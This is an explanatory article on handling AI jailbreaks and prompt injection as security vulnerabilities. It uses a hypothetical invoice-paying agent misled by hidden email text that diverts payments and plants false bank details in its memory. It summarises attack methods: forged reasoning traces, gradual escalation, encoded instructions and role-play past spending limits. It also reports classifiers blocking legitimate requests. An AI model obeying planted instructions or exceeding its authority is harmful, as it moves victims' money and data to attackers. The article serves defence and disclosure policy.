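# Treating AI jailbreaks as security failures: testing after release, memory inspection, tool restrictions and agent monitoring

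## What is a jailbreak, and what changes when a model has tools and memory?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Most of these models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and continues it by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer, the company that trains it, teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. The developer usually also adds classifiers, smaller automated systems that label inputs and outputs as allowed or suspect. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".

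Many jailbreak methods take no technical skill. In *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Business Standard, Kumari describes users who ask the model to play a character with no rules, or who disguise a request with code words or a translation. Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft described in 2024, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. Microsoft said the technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

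A successful jailbreak of a plain chatbot produces text. That text can be harmful if it explains how to do something dangerous, but a person still has to act on it. A jailbroken agent can use its tools to take the dangerous action itself.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Ordinary software gives the model its task and a list of available tools. The model writes the name of a tool and the details to fill in, such as a payee and an amount. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which writes its next step. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines an agent in similar terms.

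A session is one conversation or task run. Each session starts with a fresh context that contains nothing from the last one. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems using a set-up in which software searches the memory before each session and places whatever it finds ahead of the user's request. When the session ends, the software writes a record of what happened to the memory.

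### The invoice assistant

Suppose a company sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent has one tool for reading the accounts mailbox and another for paying suppliers from the company's bank account. It also keeps a memory of supplier preferences, such as which suppliers want the purchase order number quoted and which give a discount for payment within ten days. An email arrives that looks like an ordinary £4,800 invoice from a packaging supplier. Below the total is a line of white text on a white background, which no human reader will notice. In it, a thief writes that the supplier has changed banks and gives his own account details for this invoice and all future ones.

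The company and the sum are invented, but similar products exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a vendor and drafts the purchase documents for a person to review. Unlike an assistant that can pay, it stops at the draft. But according to the *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, Microsoft plans to eventually make optional some steps that are compulsory in the preview.

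The email is realistic too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. One of its real-world examples was an invoice email with hidden text that told the AI summarising the inbox to add a fake priority action to change a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analysed was.

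### Why a model might obey an email

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, whereas a clerk can tell a supplier's letter from an order by the finance director partly because they arrive by different routes. The sequence contains the product builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and the text of any email a tool has fetched. Software marks where each part came from with short labels called role tags, such as "user" or "tool", but these tags are also tokens in the same sequence.

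In older software, a properly built database query keeps user input in a slot that the database engine never treats as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such slot because it only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Developers do train models to give some roles priority over others, but on his account this adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

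*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much the tags count in practice. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag was in force. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on text whose style and tag disagreed. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, style outweighed the tags. When text in the style of the model's own private reasoning appeared inside user tags, the classifier gave it an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning and a 2 per cent probability of being user text.

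They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through planted instructions. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier showed the least confusion about who was speaking to 70 per cent where it showed the most. The invoice assistant may treat a line in an email as a request from the company because it sounds like one.

Few people in the field expect a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted in Fortune (2025), that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web.

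### Two attackers, two victims

The white text in the invoice is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content the model reads that it follows as if its user had given them. The attacker is a third party who may never have interacted with the assistant, and the victim is often the user.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards. For example, a company might tell its assistant never to pay more than £10,000 without a manager's approval. An employee who talks the assistant into a role-play in which the limit no longer applies has jailbroken it.

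People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in March 2024 that others kept using the term to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins its developer's trusted text to untrusted text from elsewhere, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. NIST uses the term more loosely, calling an attack "direct prompt injection" when the user is the attacker and "indirect prompt injection" when a third party is. For a deployer, the organisation that builds or runs a product with the model, the useful distinction is between a hostile user and a hostile outsider, because they call for different responses. It makes sense to suspend the account of an employee who keeps jailbreaking the assistant, but not that of a clerk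 who received an outsider's malicious email.

Jailbreaks and injections overlap. An injection can contain a jailbreak, with hidden text that first gets the model to drop its restrictions and then tells it what to do. The two can also exploit the same weakness, as an experiment by Ye and colleagues shows. They had a second model write a fake reasoning trace that justified complying with a harmful request, and appended it to the request. Sent as a user message, this is a jailbreak. Six OpenAI models from 2025 had complied with plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks between 0 and 4 per cent of the time. With the forged reasoning, three of the six complied more than 80 per cent of the time, and the GPT-5 models between 17 and 52 per cent.

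The researchers then tried a prompt injection, hiding similar forged reasoning in a web page that an agent had to summarise, alongside a command to upload a file of secrets. The attack worked in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts. Without the forgery, the command had succeeded in only 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one. In the chat version, absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60 per cent against 63). Rewording the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic style, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61 per cent to 10, which is the best evidence that their success depended on style.

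An injection often needs no jailbreak, which may be the most important difference for a deployer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do anyway, getting the text in front of the model may be enough. The invoice assistant's job is to pay suppliers, so training it to refuse malware requests does little to stop a polite note with new bank details, which doesn't look like something to refuse. Screening incoming email for hidden text, however well it works, does nothing to prevent the employee's role-play jailbreak.

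### Four steps from an email to a loss

An attack on an agent has four steps. First, malicious content reaches the model, in this case when the assistant opens the thief's email. Second, the model complies, treating the hidden line as an instruction. Third, it calls a tool or writes to memory, here by ordering the payment, saving the new bank details, or both. Fourth, something changes in the world, and £4,800 leaves the company's account. A jailbreak follows the same steps, except that the malicious content comes from the user.

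Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from how security teams describe malware. "Initial access" is the arrival of the attacker's content. "Privilege escalation", where they place jailbreaking, means getting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. "Persistence" is a write to memory or to a store of documents the model consults, and "actions on objective" is the harm itself. The other three stages describe longer campaigns, in which a model following planted instructions explores the system, takes further orders from the attacker and spreads the instructions to other applications or users. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents involving production systems. The number of attacks that pass through four or more stages is uncertain, because it is reported as at least twenty-one in the abstract and at least fifteen in the introduction, but multi-stage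 attacks are common in their sample on either count.

The steps can overlap, with an agent making a tool call while it is still working out what it is reading. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a 2026 test of Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail. Manus was fairly good at spotting hidden instructions and warning the owner, so researchers at Salt Labs wrote theirs in an obscure JavaScript encoding. Manus ran the code, apparently while trying to decode it, and warned the owner only afterward. A patch has since fixed the flaw.

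### The same email with and without tools and memory

If the model has no tools or memory, the thief's email can at worst mislead the clerk. Suppose the clerk pastes it into a chatbot, and the summary says that the packaging supplier has new bank details. The clerk may believe it and change the record, so the email can still do harm, and this is close to what the attackers in Barracuda's example wanted. But a person has to make the payment and has a chance to call the supplier first.

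Once the assistant has its payment tool, that chance may disappear. David C suggests assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the assistant's tools. For this company, that means assuming a stranger can pay anyone from its bank account, up to whatever limit the tool enforces. The £4,800 is gone, but the injection affects only that session unless the assistant opens the email again in a later one.

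If the assistant has memory, it also saves a preference to pay the packaging supplier at the thief's account. That preference remains even if someone deletes the email. When the real supplier sends a legitimate invoice a month later, the assistant looks up the preference and pays the thief another £4,800. Over a year of monthly invoices, that comes to £57,600, though the supplier would probably chase its money long before then. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the false preference is to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. Without memory, the company may leak one invoice, but a saved instruction can apply to every future one, and nobody complains because nobody is short of money.

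*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in eight agent frameworks and counted security breaks, such as an unauthorised tool call or a planted instruction saved to memory. The average break rate ranged from 29 per cent in one framework to 51 per cent in another, so the software around a model matters a good deal even when the model stays the same. Switching off memory writes in two of the agents reduced the success of two kinds of attack by up to 35 per cent. That is the best case, and the main runs used one fairly small model on question-answering research tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how much safer an invoice assistant would be without its memory.

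This kind of access is no longer unusual. According to a 2026 Menlo report cited by TechRadar, 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to financial accounts.

### Where each defence acts

Four kinds of measures help defend an AI agent against jailbreaks. Testing after release means attacking the live system, with its real tools and memory, to find failures before an outsider does. Memory inspection means checking what the agent stores and retrieves, tracing records to their source, and removing malicious ones. Tool restriction means giving the agent only the access its current task needs, with fixed limits or human approval for anything risky. Monitoring means watching the agent's actions so that a person or another system can raise an alert or stop it.

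| Step | In the invoice assistant | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content arrives | The email with the hidden line reaches the mailbox | Testing sends similar emails on purpose; memory inspection looks for planted records before a later session retrieves them |
| The model complies | The hidden line passes for a genuine request | Testing shows how often this happens; monitoring may catch the change of course |
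| The model calls a tool or writes to memory | It orders the payment and saves the new bank details | Tool restriction refuses a payment to an unapproved account; memory inspection checks the new record; monitoring can halt the call |
| Something changes in the world | Money leaves the company's account | Tool restriction caps the sum; monitoring shortens the time before someone notices |

Memory inspection is in the first row because a saved instruction starts the chain again. When the assistant retrieves the false bank details next month, they arrive as new content, so the thief does not need to send another email.

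Tool restriction is the measure that depends least on the model's judgement. If the payment tool accepts only accounts that a person has approved, the £4,800 stays in the account however the model interprets the email. David C recommends putting more effort into fixed rules that limit what a system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. But a payment rule would not stop the same assistant from saving an instruction to copy every invoice to a stranger, or from following that instruction if it can send email.

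## Should a jailbreak be handled like a software vulnerability?

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone read or change data they shouldn't, or knock a system offline. Companies have a routine for handling these. An outsider who finds one reports it privately (disclosure). Staff reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is (triage), and engineers write a fix. If somebody has already exploited the flaw, an incident team works out what they did and limits the damage. Many companies also pay outsiders for valid reports through a bug bounty. Serious flaws in software that customers install often get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue where anyone can check whether a product they use has a known flaw.

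The big AI companies disagree about whether to handle jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from one of its bounty programs but offers $50,000 for certain jailbreaks in another.

### The case for the security view

Ordinary quality testing measures how often a product fails on typical inputs. If the invoice assistant handles 10,000 genuine invoices without an error, it will probably handle the next genuine one correctly. But that record is almost no evidence of how it will handle the thief's invoice, because the thief picks his wording to make the assistant fail.

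The choice of inputs can greatly affect the results of jailbreak testing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared two ways of searching for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that each unlock a whole class of blocked behaviour. One search was random, and the other used expert knowledge to construct the attacks. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that had universal jailbreaks to find, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many. A company that tested those models only at random would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable they were.

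The attacker can also try again. If one attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, the lowest success rate that Ye and colleagues recorded when they planted instructions for agents, fifty emails give the attacker a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give an 87 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent. The same email may fail for the same reason every time, which would make those figures too high, but an attacker who rewrites it after each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Either way, stopping 98 per cent of attempts is poor protection for an agent that can pay strangers.

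The danger of a jailbreak also depends on what the system can reach. The thief's hidden line is far more dangerous once the assistant has its payment tool, so nobody can judge the danger by reading the line alone. Security teams already judge software flaws this way, treating a flaw in the payroll server as far more urgent than the same flaw in a program with no access to anything.

The last argument for handling jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities is that the methods for receiving, ranking and fixing reported flaws already exist, and they seem to work on AI systems at least some of the time. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that under certain conditions let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers combined conventional software flaws with a hijack of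 the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. It's hard to see how a company could have treated the software flaws as a security problem and the hijack as something else.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have also adapted vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, in joint work introduced by AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies thought bounties such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's could help AI safeguards as disclosure already helps ordinary software.

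Some researchers think the main gap is in how outsiders report jailbreaks to companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise argue that companies' internal evaluations are not enough and call for better ways for outsiders to report flaws.

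### Where the comparison with software is weakest

"Fix" means something different for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities, though. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box and the database runs them. Once a programmer has rewritten the query to keep user input separate from the commands, the attack fails every time, however it is worded. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. David C of the NCSC puts its peak at around 2010, and it is now rare on websites.

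A developer who learns of a jailbreak typically retrains the model or its classifiers on examples of the attack. This makes similar inputs less likely to succeed, but nobody has a way to list all the inputs that still work.

Grok is an example of a partial fix. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas that *AI Security Leaderboard* tested, they found at least as many on the newer model. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, offers a plausible explanation of why some repairs hold and others don't. He writes for 0DIN, a bounty programme with ties to Mozilla that buys reports about other companies' models. He says a jailbreak that works on only one kind of content probably exploits a narrow gap in training, which the developer can close, while one that works across several kinds suggests a structural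 weakness and is harder to patch.

Safeguards have improved despite these difficulties. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported that AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. By August 2026, the leaderboard's searches found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the models just before them. This result still offers a different kind of assurance from a rewritten database query, because it rests on two search methods having failed to find a jailbreak.

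The argument that "correct behaviour" is disputed may be harder to answer. Nobody thinks a database should run a stranger's commands, but people disagree about whether a model should recite a long passage of a novel or discuss a subject that some government censors. 0DIN counts getting past a model's refusal in either case as a jailbreak. The invoice assistant has a similar problem, because suppliers do change banks and announce it by email. An assistant that updates its records after a genuine notice is doing its job, but it has failed if it does the same after the thief's notice, even though the wording may not show which notice is genuine.

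### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy, rather than treating it as a kind of SQL injection. Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988. Users of a shared computer could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and tell it which file to write its debugging output to. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder where the system also kept its billing records. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it, although the user had no right to touch that file.

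The system can prevent that kind of confusion by making the compiler open the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own, so that the request fails. This works because the system can identify who supplied the file name.

The invoice assistant is also a deputy. It has the authority to pay, and a thief who lacks that authority can use the assistant's by sending it an email. The model has no reliable record of whose authority is behind which words, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that this problem can't be fixed, unlike the classical deputy's.

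He concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, one that persists after all the defences are in place, and that no product will remove it. Organisations have to manage it through "careful design, build, and operation". He warns buyers to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and he is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

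Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a simple design rule in an online exchange: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant would then have no access to the payment tool while reading email from the general public. This would stop a thief from using an email to trigger a payment, but the assistant could no longer do much of what the company bought it for. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the person behind one proposed solution conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

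The NCSC post is better read as a case against expecting a patch than as a case against treating these failures as security problems, which is how people sometimes take it. Security teams already manage risks that can't be patched. No software update can stop an accounts clerk from being fooled by a convincing phone call, so companies require a second signature on large payments and investigate when one goes wrong. David C worries that businesses will build AI into everything before they learn this, as they did with databases, where a decade of breaches came before safer defaults.

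His argument is about prompt injection and applies only partly to jailbreaks. The deputy comparison fits an employee who talks the assistant out of its £10,000 limit, because he gets it to use authority he doesn't have. It is little help with someone who persuades a chatbot to write malware, because the model is supplying a skill and no one's permissions are involved.

### What the bounties pay for

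Bounty rules are a good place to see what companies actually believe, because they have to attach money to it. OpenAI's older rules, on the Bugcrowd platform, kept model safety issues out on the ground that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its policy on CVE numbers, which OpenAI (2025) published in November of that year, also leaves out jailbreaks. One consequence is that a business building on an OpenAI model can't look up which jailbreaks have worked on it or whether they still do. (The policy generally gives no number to flaws on OpenAI's own servers either, so jailbreaks aren't alone in this.)

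In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. Arghire, writing in SecurityWeek, puts the top reward at $7,500.

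The 50 per cent threshold excludes a hijack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule makes sense for staff who need to reproduce a report before they can act on it, but it reflects less about how much danger the customer is in.

Universal jailbreaks about biology go to a separate private programme. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a technique that defeats a preset challenge on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.5 dropped out of scope at the end of that month. A critical flaw in the ordinary software of a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base bounty of up to $30,000, with the top payout of $172,000 reserved for exceptional finds, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

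Anthropic, by contrast, runs a public programme for jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's classifiers and draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Ordinary software flaws go through a separate channel. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the live model and its classifiers, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it is fixed. Publishing ordinary software flaws after a fix is a large part of how others learn from them, but there are clear reasons for secrecy when a jailbreak could reveal how to make biological weapons.

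Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections but accepts harmful actions, data leaks and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI system. Google bases rewards on the damage rather than the technique that caused it, so a prompt injection that makes the model say something silly earns nothing, while one that makes it change a victim's data may qualify.

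0DIN accepts reports of both jailbreaks and agent attacks. Since March 2026, a jailbreak has had to work on at least two categories of content, such as drug synthesis and copyright violation. Agent attacks qualify if they involve private data and lead to unauthorised reading, writing or running of code, unless they depend on the victim pasting the attacker's prompt into the agent. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. 0DIN no longer accepts drug-recipe bypasses on Claude models, including Fable 5.

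| Programme | Jailbreaks | Hijacked agents | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded | Accepted if the attack works at least half the time | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal, biology only | Not covered | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biology only | Not covered | $35,000 |
| Google, AI programme (SecurityWeek) | Excluded | Harmful actions and data leaks accepted | $20,000 |
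| 0DIN | Accepted across two or more content categories | Accepted if private data is involved | $1,000 for a jailbreak |

### Vendors at large

Beyond these companies, which have thought about the question, the best evidence comes from Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for their disclosure policies on bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts. They found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, and two researchers who separately coded a sample of 100 largely agreed. They also traced 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

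Thirty-six per cent of the companies had no channel for reporting a vulnerability of any kind, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies. Among those that did, acceptance depended heavily on how the policy described the problem. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, compared with ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection and three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks.

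The reasons for exclusion summarize the objections to the security view fairly well. Eight vendors wanted demonstrable impact, seven regarded the "attack" as the model behaving as expected, and five cited the difficulty of reproducing it. Google turned jailbreaks away on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and might be infeasible to prevent fully.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of private programmes, and their data end in August 2025, before Google's new programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. So the 18 per cent measures what vendors had published by then, and the share that would fix a serious AI flaw is probably higher.

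### Harm from content and harm from actions

There is a respectable case for not handling jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities, because many of them produce text that anyone could find in a few minutes. Google (2023) explicitly excluded harmful answers that are already available online, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a similar rule for information that is easy to find with a search engine. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. The Forum adds that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

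The weakness a jailbreak exploits is also often a useful feature. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which comes with something useful and needs protections against exploitation at scale. Role-play is one example, since novelists want it and jailbreakers rely on it. The ability to read encoded text is another. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, which no one expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters.

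When the harm comes from content, the argument that people can find the same content elsewhere is good only while it's true, and it becomes less true as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers working against deployed safeguards. It found that jailbroken models keep their capabilities, even though a jailbreak may require the model to answer in cipher, as 19 of the 28 did, or to keep up an elaborate pretence. So if a model can help with something that a search engine can't, a good jailbreak gives the attacker that help more or less intact. That is a reason to treat a universal jailbreak for biological weapons as a serious vulnerability, while still treating one that produces a rude limerick as minor.

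The argument that a jailbreak only gives an attacker what is available elsewhere doesn't apply to harmful actions. He can't get the company's £4,800 or its customer list elsewhere. Since a customer list can leak as text, the distinction that matters isn't between text and tool calls, but whether the attacker got something that only this system could give him. The useful-feature argument is stronger, because the company does want an assistant that reads email and pays bills. But it can keep the feature and put a fixed limit on the payment tool, which is a normal security repair even though the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

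This way of sorting also shows a gap in the bounties. Google's point that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable for a free chatbot, but not for the employee who role-plays his way past the £10,000 limit, because his session can spend the company's money. The programmes that pay for hijacked agents are mostly designed for cases where an outsider attacks an innocent user, and the ones that pay for jailbreaks look for universal techniques or several categories of forbidden content. His trick fits neither, so the company that deployed the assistant will probably have to find and fix it on its own.

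## How serious is a given jailbreak, and how should an organisation respond?

The AI industry has no agreed way to decide how urgently a jailbreak needs fixing. In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, offline for nineteen days. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each drafted a rating scheme. Both schemes rate how much a jailbreak helps with cyberattacks, so neither is much use to the company with the invoice assistant.

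### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied.

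Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the US government. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too.

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from the models. CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that these powers had never been used to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

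Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's main finding was that weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. Every one of the at least eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, only routine defensive work that the model's safeguards blocked out of caution.

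Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times could still have up to a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

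The new classifier also stops more legitimate requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a figure for the attacks the classifier blocks but none for the legitimate requests it stops. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter post about the episode, the writer describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, which triggered the classifier and sent the request to Opus 4.8.

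The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Fortune described the outcome as "a fragile truce" in its headline for *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Not everyone accepted that the risk had been small. While the controls were still in force, CNAS described the severity as contested. Resilient Cyber says the government was concerned that people could jailbreak a leading model into producing offensive hacking tools, and that the wrong people having those tools would be a national security risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who call this jailbreak "alleged" and "narrow", still consider limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas dangerous.

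The two sides may have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, and its case on that point is good, because an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write gives an attacker very little. Officials had reason to look at the model behind the safeguards, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more protection. A limited jailbreak might have led to a broader one, and tests on weaker models can't rule that out.

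### The safety margin

Anthropic's own account of Fable 5's jailbreak depends on the idea of a safety margin, and the idea is useful for any filter. A classifier has to draw a line between requests that look safe and requests that don't. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
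| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system to test it | Block, because the model can't tell who has permission |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, so a disguised malicious request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

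Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 10,000 security questions a day and ten come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops eight attackers and 100 honest users, while a wide margin stops nine attackers and 500 honest users. Stopping the one extra attacker therefore means refusing 400 more honest users. That may be a good trade if the model can break into a bank, but a terrible one if it can't.

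Anthropic also uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests in the margin, which the classifier should have blocked but which were unlikely to lead to harm. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, so its severity is usually low to moderate. Anthropic is most worried about universal jailbreaks, which open up a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

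FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). One that works on 70 per cent doesn't count, though it would still be very valuable to an attacker. FAR.AI also gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is perhaps the more useful measure. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none, FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200.

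Barton-Cooper and Gleave (Gleave runs FAR.AI) write, though, that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber also mentions that a well-known jailbreaker, "Pliny the Liberator", claims to have broken Fable 5, but that claim doesn't establish how much the jailbreak unlocked.

### Two rating schemes

In July, shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware also called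 the framework and Anthropic's scale "strikingly similar", but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in developing the framework.

Both have four axes, under slightly different names.

| | Anthropic's CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 to 4. At 4, the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 to 3. At 3, the model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
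| Breadth, or scope | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability; higher for more targets and types of attack | 0 if it works for one action or target; 3 if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher the less effort and skill with language models it takes | 0 if a highly skilled person must steer it; 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack |
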